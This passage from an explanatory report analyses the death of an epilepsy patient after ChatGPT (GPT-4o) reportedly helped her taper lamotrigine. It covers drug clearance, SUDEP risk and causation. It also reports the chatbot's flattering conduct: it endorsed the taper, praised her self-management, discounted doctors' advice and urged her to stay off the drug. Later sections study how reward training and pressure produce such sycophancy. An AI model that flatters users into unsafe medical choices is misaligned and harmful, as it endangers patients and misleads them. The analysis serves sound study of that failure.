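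When the level of lamotrigine falls, the drug comes off the channels and the cells can fire in bursts again, so seizures can return. Stopping some other drugs, such as barbiturates and benzodiazepines, carries an extra danger because the brain has adapted to them, and for a while it is more excitable than it was before treatment. It's less certain how far this happens with lamotrigine. A slow taper gives the brain time to undo any such adaptation, but it can't replace the drug's protection against seizures.

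### How quickly the drug leaves the blood

The liver clears most of the lamotrigine a person takes. In adults who take no interacting drugs, the half-life is about 25 to 33 hours. Among other epilepsy drugs, carbamazepine and phenytoin speed up this clearance and shorten the half-life to about 14 hours, while valproate slows it and lengthens the half-life to about 60 hours. Contraceptive pills that contain oestrogen can roughly halve the level of lamotrigine in the blood. The FDA therefore warns doctors on the label for Lamictal, the original brand of lamotrigine, that most patients who start or stop such pills will need a different dose.

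Laboratories commonly use a range of about 3 to 15 micrograms per millilitre for lamotrigine, close to the 3 to 14 in the complaint. The range is only a rough guide, because some people have no seizures at levels below it and others still have them near the top. The FDA has never set an official range. A doctor usually learns more by comparing a patient's level with that patient's earlier results.

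The body removes the same fraction of the remaining lamotrigine from the blood every hour (first-order decay). If C is the level at the last dose and T is the half-life, the level after time t is C × (1/2)^(t/T).

An adult weighing 60 kilograms clears lamotrigine from about 50 litres of blood plasma a day. On 400 milligrams a day, the estimated typical level is therefore 400 ÷ 50 = 8 milligrams per litre, or 8 micrograms per millilitre. Falling from 8 to the 0.64 reported after Wan's death is a drop by a factor of 12.5, which takes about 3.64 half-lives (2^3.64 ≈ 12.5). With a half-life of 25 hours, that is 91 hours, or a little under four days.

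This time applies to someone who stops suddenly at the full dose. Wan tapered, so her level was already lower when she took her last dose and took less time to reach 0.64. Interacting drugs would also change the time, as these examples show.

| Situation at the last dose | Level then (micrograms per ml) | Half-life | Time to reach 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose, no interacting drugs | 8 | 25 hours | 3.8 days |
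| Full dose, slower clearance | 8 | 33 hours | 5.0 days |
| Level already reduced by a taper | 2 | 25 hours | 1.7 days |
| Full dose, also taking carbamazepine | 4 | 14 hours | 1.5 days |
| Full dose, also taking valproate | 16 | 59 hours | 11.4 days |

The example with a taper fits the reported dates well, since the plan ended around 10 February and Wan died on about the 12th. Based on the measurement, she took some lamotrigine within about five days of her death, unless something was slowing her clearance. So if ChatGPT did speed up the taper, as WPXI reports, the taper probably ended no more than a few days early.

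But the level can't show that she had stopped altogether, because someone still taking about 30 milligrams a day would have roughly the same amount in her blood. The evidence that she had stopped comes from the chat logs, where she discussed staying at zero or restarting.

### Why a level measured after death is uncertain

After death, some drugs seep out of organs such as the liver and lungs into nearby blood. This can make the reading from heart blood higher than the reading from a leg vein, so pathologists prefer to sample the leg. Drugs can also break down in the body or in the sample tube, which lowers the reading. Wan's friends found her about two days after she died, long enough for either change to occur.

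A post-mortem lamotrigine level is also hard to compare with the normal range. Laboratories base that range on living patients, usually using plasma or serum (blood without its cells) taken just before the next dose. Post-mortem laboratories often test whole blood from someone who died at an unknown time after the last tablet.

An error of 50 per cent in either direction would still leave Wan's level far below 3, so the finding that she had very little lamotrigine in her blood is fairly reliable. Any precise estimate of when she took her last dose would not be reliable. The most useful comparison would be a level her doctors measured while she was taking 400 milligrams. If her level was normally around 4 instead of 8, it fell by less than the typical case suggests, though the drop was still large.

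### Three dangers in the plan

The FDA and the manufacturer, GSK, both tell doctors taking a patient off lamotrigine to "taper over a period of at least 2 weeks". PrescriberPoint's *Lamotrigine Prescribing Information* allows a faster withdrawal for safety concerns, which would include a serious rash. Wan's taper was much longer than two weeks, so its speed alone may not be the main fault in the plan.

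A trial in children also found that a longer taper didn't significantly reduce the risk that seizures would return (Tennison et al., 1994). The children had been free of seizures for at least two years and were randomly assigned to come off their drugs over six weeks or nine months. But 25 days is shorter than six weeks, and Wan was far from seizure-free. A slower taper would at least have given her more time to notice warning signs while she still had some protection.

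Stopping an effective drug while she still had seizures was a greater danger. Even a carefully paced taper from ChatGPT would have left her with no lamotrigine and, as far as anyone has reported, nothing in its place. When neurologists withdraw a drug from someone with active epilepsy, it is usually because the drug has failed or is doing harm, and they commonly build up a replacement first.

Seizures tend to follow when a patient's epilepsy drugs are reduced. In epilepsy monitoring units, doctors lower the doses to bring on seizures that they can record, often to find out whether surgery could help. A seizure that used to stay in one part of the brain may then spread and become a tonic-clonic seizure. Doctors accept this risk because staff watch the patient day and night. Wan's doctors had discussed surgery, so she might have gone through this procedure, with nurses nearby.

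She was alone at home, and no doctor knew about the taper. A neurologist could have prescribed a fast-acting drug for long seizures, asked a friend to stay overnight and told her which symptoms meant she should stop the taper. *SUDEP update 2026*, a review of recent research by Ryvlin and Rheims (2026), describes smartwatch software that detects convulsive seizures with apparently high accuracy. An alarm is only useful if somebody can come quickly, so she would have had to tell someone.

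She may not have known that her epilepsy could kill her in her sleep. Ryvlin and Rheims cite surveys in which many neurologists rarely or never mentioned sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) to their patients, though these surveys come from Europe and Egypt and are weak evidence about her own care. If nobody had told her, she may have thought she was risking a few more seizures for clearer speech.

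Restarting lamotrigine also required a doctor because of the risk of severe rash. According to the boxed warning in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Lamictal xr*, about 3 in 1,000 adults who take lamotrigine with other epilepsy drugs develop a serious rash, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. A patient should restart at a low dose after five half-lives without the drug, which is about five days for someone like the 60-kilogram adult above.

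Wan had probably been off lamotrigine for less time than that when she asked ChatGPT about restarting. A doctor might have been able to put her back on it without going back to the starting dose, and could have protected her in the meantime with another drug that works within hours.

### Trials of stopping epilepsy drugs

Researchers have tested withdrawal mainly in people whose seizures had stopped. In the largest trial, which Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1991, 1,013 people who had gone at least two years without a seizure either continued their drugs or came off them slowly. Two years later, 41 per cent of those assigned to withdrawal had relapsed, compared with 22 per cent of those who had continued.

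A smaller Norwegian trial (Lossius and colleagues, 2008) measured cognitive performance as well as seizures in 160 adults who took a single drug and had also been seizure-free for over two years. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the real drug. Within a year, seizures had returned in 15 per cent of those who stopped and 7 per cent of those who continued. With so few patients, chance could account for this difference. But among those who stopped, the share with normal results on all the cognitive tests rose from 11 to 28 per cent.

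The Norwegian result is the best argument for Wan's original idea, since some people do think more clearly after coming off epilepsy drugs. The idea was reasonable to raise with a neurologist. But the people in that trial were not having seizures, which can also impair memory and language. If Wan's seizures increased when she reduced her dose, they could easily have cancelled out any benefit.

Both trials understate her risk. Participants had to have gone at least two years without a seizure, while she was having several a month. Her doctors had already tried other drugs without success, whereas many participants had epilepsy that was easy to control or had gone away. Participants also came off their drugs under medical care. The trials counted how many people had another seizure, so they can't show how much withdrawal raises the risk of death.

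Nobody is likely to run a randomised trial on patients like Wan, because no ethics committee would let researchers withdraw an effective drug from people with uncontrolled epilepsy and send them home without a replacement. The closest evidence comes from trials that added a new drug to existing treatment, some of which recorded deaths.

### The judgement of Wan's neurologist

Nicholas Poolos, Wan's neurologist, is one of the heads of UW Medicine's regional epilepsy centre in Seattle. 凤凰网 reports that he ruled out a taper for her and thought that telling her to stop the drug would amount to malpractice, since it was clearly working.

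Poolos's opinion deserves a lot of weight because he had treated her and knew how often she had seizures before and after her dose went up. The public accounts leave it unclear whether lamotrigine was responsible for all of her improvement. If another epilepsy drug had caused most of the improvement and she kept taking it, losing lamotrigine would have mattered less. But Poolos evidently believed that lamotrigine was helping her.

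However, he isn't a neutral expert. He has some reason to emphasise what ChatGPT did, because his patient died after secretly stopping a drug, and people may ask whether her doctors should have noticed or taken her complaints about her speech more seriously. But his view that a patient who still has seizures should keep taking a drug that works is standard in neurology, and OpenAI would struggle to find a specialist who would defend the plan.

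The malpractice remark is about how a doctor should act. It doesn't establish that the taper killed her, because bad medical advice often does no harm. His opinion on the cause of death would depend on the same records and studies as anyone else's.

### How people die of SUDEP

The review *Forensic neuropathology* (2026) describes SUDEP as "by definition, a diagnosis of exclusion". The pathologist has to rule out injury, drowning, heart disease, bleeding in the brain and poisoning. A very long seizure (status epilepticus) counts as a separate cause of death. A low level of epilepsy medication doesn't rule out SUDEP, and the diagnosis doesn't require evidence that the person had a seizure just before death.

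Harrison Dupré writes that Wan "died of a seizure", which is probably right but goes further than the medical examiner's finding. A bitten tongue would suggest a tonic-clonic seizure, though its absence would prove little. It would also help to know whether Wan's friends found her in bed and face down.

SUDEP is rare among people with epilepsy as a whole, at about 1.2 deaths per 1,000 people a year (Jiang, Varughese and Kothare, *Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy*, 2025). The rate is much higher when drugs don't stop the seizures. The review *Seizures beget more than seizures* (2025) cites up to 9.3 per 1,000 a year among candidates for epilepsy surgery, patients who resemble Wan. At that rate, her chance of dying of SUDEP in any given 27 days was about 1 in 1,450, even with no taper.

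The leading explanation for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) is that a seizure disrupts the parts of the brainstem that control breathing. Some of the best evidence comes from MORTEMUS, a 2013 study of patients who died or nearly died while being recorded in epilepsy monitoring units. In the recorded deaths, the patient breathed rapidly after a tonic-clonic seizure, and within about three minutes both breathing and heartbeat faltered. Some patients recovered briefly, but their breathing stopped for good within 11 minutes of the end of the seizure, and then their hearts stopped.

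Since then, according to Ryvlin and Rheims, researchers have recorded both breathing and heartbeat in only one more seizure-triggered death. Breathing again stopped before the heart did. The man had had only three seizures in his life, so having had few seizures doesn't rule out SUDEP.

Researchers have also recorded four cases of SUDEP with no seizure beforehand, and breathing failed first in these too. But three of the four patients had electrodes inside their skulls at the time, which may have contributed to their deaths, so these cases are weak evidence about people at home. A seizure remains the most likely trigger for Wan's death.

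Animal experiments suggest that several seizures within a few days may be more dangerous than one. Ryvlin and Rheims describe studies in which each additional seizure further weakened the animals' breathing and made it more likely to stop afterward. If Wan had several seizures during the taper, this effect may have made her last one more dangerous. Researchers have not established that this happens in people, and the animals in these experiments may die in a different way from most people who die of SUDEP.

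### Risk factors and Wan's case

Tonic-clonic seizures are the strongest common risk factor for sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). The review *The Role of Loss‐of‐Function KCNH2 Variants in Cardiac Arrhythmias* (2026) reports that, compared with never having had one, having one or two a year raises the risk 5- to 22-fold, and having three or more raises it 15- to 32-fold. A person who goes from no tonic-clonic seizures to one a month therefore faces a far higher risk of SUDEP, even if her total number of seizures hardly changes.

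The type of seizures Wan had is one of the most important unknowns in the case. The episode on the sofa and the silence on the phone sound more like seizures in which a person loses awareness without convulsing. Yang's *Woman, 31, dies after ChatGPT convinced her it was a good idea* also describes the silence as an apparent seizure, but Wan's father was on the phone and could not see her. If she rarely or never had tonic-clonic seizures before the taper, her risk of SUDEP would have been fairly low while she took lamotrigine, and a death so soon after she stopped would point strongly to the withdrawal. If she was already having tonic-clonic seizures every month, OpenAI could more plausibly argue that she might have died anyway. Her neurology records should show whether she had tonic-clonic seizures before the taper, and how often.

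People with epilepsy who live alone are also at higher risk of SUDEP. Ryvlin and Rheims describe an American study that followed 2,468 people with epilepsy, 38 of whom died of SUDEP. Those who lived alone had 7.6 times the risk of the others. The estimate rests on few deaths, but a case report, *Unexpected cardiorespiratory findings postictally and at rest weeks prior to SUDEP*, also cites a raised risk, of about five times. According to *Sudden death in epilepsy: the overlap between cardiac and neurological factors* (2024), people who both had convulsions and didn't share a bedroom had 67 times the odds of SUDEP.

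A likely reason is that a companion can turn a person over, clear her airway or call for help. The review *Current perspectives in sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP)* reports that nearly two thirds of SUDEP cases occur in bed, mostly with the person lying face down. Wan sent her last message after 11 p.m. and died on or about the following day, which is consistent with a death during the night.

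She had lived alone for years, so that part of her risk existed with or without the taper. But living alone also made each additional seizure more likely to be fatal. When additional seizures lead to deaths among people who have nobody to help them, those deaths are partly due to the increase in seizures, even though company might have prevented some of them.

Ryvlin and Rheims report that 24 per cent of people in a series of 407 SUDEP cases had not been taking their drugs properly. In another study, blood tests after death put the share at 22 per cent. Most people who die of SUDEP therefore appear to have been taking their medication, and OpenAI could point to this. But these shares don't measure how dangerous it is to stop, because researchers would also need to know how many living patients don't take their drugs properly.

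Studies with such a comparison do find a higher risk. Faught and colleagues (2008) followed more than 33,000 American patients and found that the death rate from all causes was about 3.3 times as high in periods when they weren't taking their epilepsy drugs properly. Sveinsson and colleagues (2020) compared SUDEP cases in Sweden with other people with epilepsy and found that the odds of SUDEP were about 2.7 times as high for patients whose medical records noted that they weren't taking their drugs as prescribed. Some of the higher risk may be due to depression, alcohol or a chaotic life, which can lead people to miss medication and also endanger them in other ways.

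*Ranking the Leading Risk Factors for Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy* (2017) combined results from earlier studies and gave more weight to the more precise ones. Having had a seizure in the past year while taking no epilepsy drug ranked third, according to the editorial *Sudden Death in Epilepsy* (2018). Wan was in this position after she stopped lamotrigine, unless she was taking another epilepsy drug. Taking more than three drugs at once was also a ranked risk factor, most likely because doctors prescribe so many only when epilepsy is severe.

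Randomised trials avoid much of this difficulty because chance decides who gets the drug. In a 2011 analysis, Ryvlin, Rheims and Michel Cucherat combined 112 trials in which people with uncontrolled seizures received either a new drug or a placebo on top of their usual treatment. The SUDEP rate was 0.9 per 1,000 people a year on effective doses and 6.9 on placebo. These rates are based on only about 20 deaths, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

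This is the closest available comparison to Wan's case. The patients had epilepsy that was hard to treat, and the placebo group lacked a drug that might have helped, much as Wan lacked lamotrigine at the end of her life. However, the trials tested adding a drug, whereas Wan stopped taking one. Many trial patients also got little benefit from the new drug, while Wan's neurologist believed lamotrigine was working for her. This suggests she had more to lose by going without her drug than the average trial patient did.

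Epilepsy surgery provides independent evidence that people are safer when they have fewer seizures. Ryvlin and Rheims cite a British study of 1,062 patients in which the SUDEP rate after surgery was 0.84 per 1,000 people a year, compared with at least 4 in people with drug-resistant epilepsy who don't have surgery. Surgeons choose their patients, so the groups may have differed from the start. But among patients who had surgery, those whose seizures continued were more likely to die of seizure-related causes.

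Ryvlin and Rheims write that people who live alone, miss their medication, have had tonic-clonic seizures at night and have had at least one in the past year die of SUDEP at a rate of 1.8 per 1,000 a year. They say this is 350 times the rate in people with none of these risk factors. The two numbers don't fit together well, and the intended rate was probably 18 per 1,000. A rate of 1.8 is only slightly above the average for everyone with epilepsy, which is hard to believe for a group with every major risk.

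### Whether the taper caused her death

There is good evidence that Wan had very little lamotrigine in her blood, and that people with epilepsy as severe as hers have more seizures, and more dangerous ones, when they come off an effective drug. A seizure probably triggered her death, since most recorded cases of SUDEP begin with one. It is less clear whether that seizure would have happened if she had stayed on 400 milligrams, because she was having several a month at that dose, and any of them might have been fatal.

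The reported silent phone call and lost time on the sofa would be alarming in a healthy person, but a few such episodes in four weeks is about what she had before the taper. They would be evidence of harm if they were longer, closer together or of a different kind than before. The phone call lasted two minutes or more, which is long for a seizure of this sort and is some evidence that her seizures had changed. A diary or her earlier messages to ChatGPT might describe enough episodes for a proper comparison.

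Poor sleep and the pressure to find a job also made her more likely to have seizures. But the taper may have caused some of the poor sleep, and if so, the lack of sleep was one of the ways the taper harmed her.

The studies allow a rough estimate of the share of deaths among people who stop the drug that would not have happened at that time if they had kept taking it. If stopping multiplies a person's risk by k, that share is about (k − 1)/k, so a doubled risk gives 50 per cent. The sevenfold difference in the placebo trials gives 86 per cent, or 44 per cent at the low end of the trials' margin of error, where the risk is about 1.8 times as high. Faught's figure of 3.3 gives 70 per cent, and the Swedish figure gives about 63 per cent.

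These are averages over people who differ from Wan, and Faught's figure covers deaths from any cause. Still, two features of her case raise the estimate. She lost nearly all of a drug that seems to have been working, and she died within days of her dose reaching zero. The timing could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the withdrawal caused her death.

The taper therefore probably caused her death, in the sense that she would most likely have survived that February if she had stayed on lamotrigine. The case for this is circumstantial, and an expert on either side could overstate it. It would be considerably weaker if records showed frequent tonic-clonic seizures before January, and very strong if they showed that lamotrigine had stopped them.

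## GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users

Sycophancy is the usual explanation for why ChatGPT, despite its safety training, helped Wan plan the taper that may have killed her. IT之家's *ChatGPT被指教唆癫痫患者减药致其去世，OpenAI遭起诉* (2026) notes that critics had already faulted GPT-4o, the model she used, for constantly affirming users and drawing them into something like a friendship. OpenAI has described how the tendency got worse in one version of the model, and researchers have measured it on medical questions. Sycophancy explains much of what ChatGPT told Wan, but it doesn't fit one of the worst exchanges in her logs well.

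### How training rewards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps the company then uses to make the model useful in conversation. In the first, the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them on several measures, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

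Some of the measures reflect whether people like an answer. In a common method, human raters pick the better of two answers to the same question, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Even without being told to favour agreement, raters may lean slightly towards an answer that takes the user's side because it is pleasant to read or because they can't check the facts. If they do, the reward model gives the agreeable answer a slightly higher score.

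Training can turn raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an accurate one 55 times in 100. The formula scores the agreeable answer higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and developers set its strength with a number, β. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the best-scoring trained model gives the agreeable one with odds of e^(0.2/β) to 1. With β at 0.1, that is about 7.4 to 1, or 88 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones for GPT-4o, and a reward for accuracy would make the agreeable answer less likely.

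Other companies' models also tend to agree with users. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants on four kinds of task and concluded that it probably came from how developers train such models.

ChatGPT users can also rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used these ratings in training. The ratings help identify plainly bad answers, but people tend to give them soon after reading. A user who likes being told that she can stop taking a drug may press thumbs-up, and the rating won't change if she has a seizure two weeks later.

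The wording of a question can also encourage a chatbot to agree. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, contrasts asking which drug is best for a condition with asking whether a particular drug will work for it. The second question invites a yes. Wan's question in January also invited a yes, because she asked whether she could take less lamotrigine and gave a reason for wanting to.

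Memory can carry this tendency from one chat into the next. If ChatGPT has stored a note that a user distrusts doctors or is sensitive to medication, it can fit its answer to that note even in a chat where she mentions neither. OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

The model generates each reply in a chat from the text that came before, including its own earlier replies. Once that text contains an endorsement of a taper and a timetable, the model is most likely to keep helping the user carry out the plan. Nothing requires it to reconsider whether the plan was sound.

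### The April 2025 update

PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That was about 15 months after Wan's logs begin. OpenAI kept changing the model, and the update that made it notorious finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks as a further reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial by themselves, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

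OpenAI said the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. The BBC reported at the time that a Reddit user said ChatGPT had praised their decision to stop taking medication.

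The second example closely resembles Wan's case, but it is one person's account, and without the whole conversation it's hard to know what led up to the praise. It matters more as a public warning, made months before Wan began to taper.

OpenAI responded quickly to the complaints. On Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

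In its fuller post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI explained why it had not stopped the launch. The automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Such a trial was badly suited to finding the problem, since users like a sycophantic model in the short run. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the other figures looked good.

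Rolling back the April update did not remove sycophancy from GPT-4o. It restored the previous version, and OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". IT之家 dates Wan's questions about her antidepressant to May 2025, so ChatGPT's assurance that she could cut the pills without telling her doctor came after OpenAI had returned to what it called more balanced behaviour. That exchange is better evidence about the model Wan was using than the April update's output.

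### Weaker safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI admitted more broadly in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a person first mentioned suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

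On the first day of Wan's plan, ChatGPT similarly advised her to consult a doctor and then, within hours, praised her for managing her own medication. But OpenAI had specifically trained its models to respond to suicidal intent, and the August statement mentions no comparable training about stopping a prescribed drug. ChatGPT may have given its first caution only because it tended to add "ask your doctor" to medical answers, in which case there was little safeguard to weaken.

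Another example in the same statement is closer to what happened to Wan. OpenAI described a hypothetical user who has gone two nights without sleep and now feels invincible and able to drive around the clock. It conceded that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. The user mistakes a physical warning sign for a strength, much as ChatGPT took Wan's trouble with reading for a sign of recovery. OpenAI said it was working on a fix in an update to GPT-5, its newer model, and didn't mention one for GPT-4o.

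In May 2026, three months after Wan's death, OpenAI was still working on dangers that build up gradually, and it announced changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

### Withdrawal, return and final removal

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that the model came back only for paying subscribers and some users had grown attached to it.

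In its August statement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25 per cent less often than GPT-4o. A later comparison put the reduction at 39 to 52 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Neither figure concerns medication, so GPT-5 might have failed Wan too. But OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o, largely because some customers preferred it, even though it knew the model handled vulnerable people worse. The argument for letting adults choose the product they like is weaker when the quality they like may be part of the danger.

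On 29 January 2026, the day of Wan's doctor's appointment, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI removed it on schedule. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company kept the model available through its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software.

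In January 2026, Wan was using GPT-4o, which was no longer ChatGPT's standard model, so she almost certainly had a paid subscription and had picked the model herself. She had talked to it for hours at a time and may have chosen it because she was used to how it talked, not because she wanted flattery.

The published accounts name the model but not the exact version, though it can't have been the withdrawn April update. That episode shows that OpenAI knew GPT-4o could become sycophantic and that ordinary training decisions could cause this, but her parents would need evidence about the version running in January.

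Some of the replies may not have come from GPT-4o. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would begin sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. ChatGPT's exported records normally name the model behind each reply, so the full logs should show which model wrote what. The occasional messages that told Wan to trust her doctors are especially worth checking. If another model wrote those, GPT-4o gave her that advice less often than it appears.

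### Experiments on medical sycophancy

A model can give a false medical answer because it lacks the knowledge, or because it goes along with the user despite having it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) set out to isolate the second cause. They took 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name, as Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. In earlier work, they had found that the models could match such names almost perfectly. They then asked five models for text that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs, such as an explanation of why one was safer.

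GPT-4o complied all 50 times. So did GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The most resistant model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, refused 21 times.

The team then changed the instructions. When the prompt said that refusing was allowed, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests. When the prompt also told it to recall the facts about the drugs first, it refused 47 and correctly explained that the two names referred to the same drug. GPT-4o had the relevant knowledge throughout, and a little extra instruction was enough to get it to use that knowledge. OpenAI could put a general permission to refuse into its system prompt, but a reminder of the relevant fact is harder to supply in advance because OpenAI would have to guess what the user will get wrong.

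Further training also worked. After being trained on 300 examples, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, compared with 12 before, but it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance. Refusing a quarter of legitimate requests would be a serious drawback in a chatbot that answers ordinary health questions, though 20 are too few to estimate the rate well.

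These were single messages making deliberately absurd requests. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a conversation in *Why LLMs Give In*. They paired 500 medical questions with physician-checked false claims and ran 1.2 million trials on five models that anyone can download. When the false claim came with the question, the models endorsed it 2.53 per cent of the time. When a model had already answered correctly and the user then objected, it gave up its answer 6.99 per cent of the time.

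Users who cited invented sources in their objection succeeded less often than users who just insisted. The models seemed to examine a source more closely than a bare objection. Wan's distrust of doctors was an attitude with no source to examine, which is some reason to think the model was poorly placed to resist it.

The models still kept the right answer more than nine times in ten, and OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B gave in less than 1 per cent of the time. But rates varied more from question to question than from model to model, so a model with a low average may still give in easily on particular subjects. The test conversations also had only two turns. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research in which pressure over many turns keeps raising the failure rate in general conversation, while in medical conversations many models give in at the first objections.

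Newer commercial models do better but still sometimes give in to users. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. After each model ranked its five most likely diagnoses, a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns, without adding any symptoms. The models moved the patient's diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2 per cent of conversations, and in 32.1 per cent when it was a close alternative to the correct one.

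For these close alternatives, the rate was 10.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which were then the free models in two of the most widely used assistants. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never agreed and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 2.8 per cent of the time. But pressure evidently also led Luna to change its answer without agreeing with the patient. With close alternatives, it abandoned its original leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of conversations, mostly for a third condition that the patient hadn't mentioned.

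The models were especially likely to accept the belief of a simulated patient who claimed to have a rare case and a long history of doctors dismissing it, doing so 43 per cent of the time. Wan, too, told ChatGPT that she distrusted doctors. The comparison is limited because Manoranjan and colleagues did not test GPT-4o and were studying diagnosis, where a false belief may lead to a needless test. They did not measure how often a model would help a patient stop a drug.

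### Effects on the person asking

The harm also depends on whether people believe a flattering answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

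The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own, over eight turns, with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to try to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic answers more, rated them as better and were keener to use the model again. This preference feeds back into training when developers reward what users like.

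Neither a warm tone nor being told that the advice came from an AI clearly changed how people judged the quarrel, so a disclaimer or a drier style might have done little for Wan. The effect was larger among people who thought the adviser was objective. ChatGPT may have seemed more impartial than doctors when it told Wan that their advice often comes from avoiding risk.

These were mostly everyday quarrels, and the researchers measured what people intended to do after one conversation. Someone deciding about her own medication has more at stake, which might make her more sceptical. But Wan also had hundreds of conversations that could be persuasive, and strongly wanted the answer to be yes.

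### What fits in Wan's logs, and what doesn't

ChatGPT's change from caution to praise on the first day fits sycophancy well, and so does its reply about doctors' motives. Its responses to Wan's 158 worries can also fit, even though a model that agreed with everything would have agreed that she had reason to worry. Cheng and colleagues distinguish agreeing with a statement from affirming the person. In their example, somebody says "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them, which contradicts the user but still flatters them. Many of ChatGPT's reassurances to Wan similarly dismissed her fear while approving of her plan.

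According to 凤凰网, ChatGPT insisted on staying at a zero dose when she asked about resuming lamotrigine. This is harder to explain as sycophancy, because a sycophantic model would probably have given in, as models in the experiments sometimes did.

There are at least two plausible explanations. The model may still have been agreeing with Wan, but with what she had wanted in January. The weeks of text before that question, and perhaps ChatGPT's stored notes, described a woman who wanted to be off the drug, and a reply urging her to persevere was consistent with that. Alternatively, the model may have made a grave error that was not sycophancy, by applying advice to persevere that can be reasonable with some other medicines to an epilepsy drug.

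Wan's logs aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because they contain little about what produced ChatGPT's replies. If the cause was sycophancy, the model would have answered differently had the user wanted something else. To test this, researchers would have to rerun the conversation, changing one thing at a time. They could remove the stored notes, keep only the last few messages, or rewrite Wan's side so that she hopes to stay on lamotrigine. They would have to repeat each test many times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If GPT-4o gave the same bad advice to a new user who stated no preference, ignorance would be the better explanation. If it did so only after weeks of conversation, the long context would be the most likely cause.

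The version of GPT-4o available through the API may not match the one that ran in ChatGPT in January 2026, so a proper test needs OpenAI to supply the ChatGPT version, along with its system prompt and Wan's stored notes. Even a successful test would not show what in training caused the behaviour. Tracing it to users' ratings or any other reward would require access to OpenAI's training records.

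## OpenAI's rules on medical advice and its reply to the suit

OpenAI had published rules under which GPT-4o should have answered Wan differently. They appear in the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. In the complaint, Wan's parents allege that users may override the rule on medical advice but not the one on copyright. Their allegation, which is partly right, would mean that OpenAI protected songwriters and publishers more firmly than patients.

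### Levels of authority

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 27 October and again on 18 December 2025, so the December version was in force when Wan asked about lamotrigine in January. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December revision added principles for users under 18 and otherwise made only "minor edits and clarifications". The October wording is therefore a good guide to the rules that applied to Wan's chats. A copy of the December introduction on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, lists the same levels of authority as the October version.

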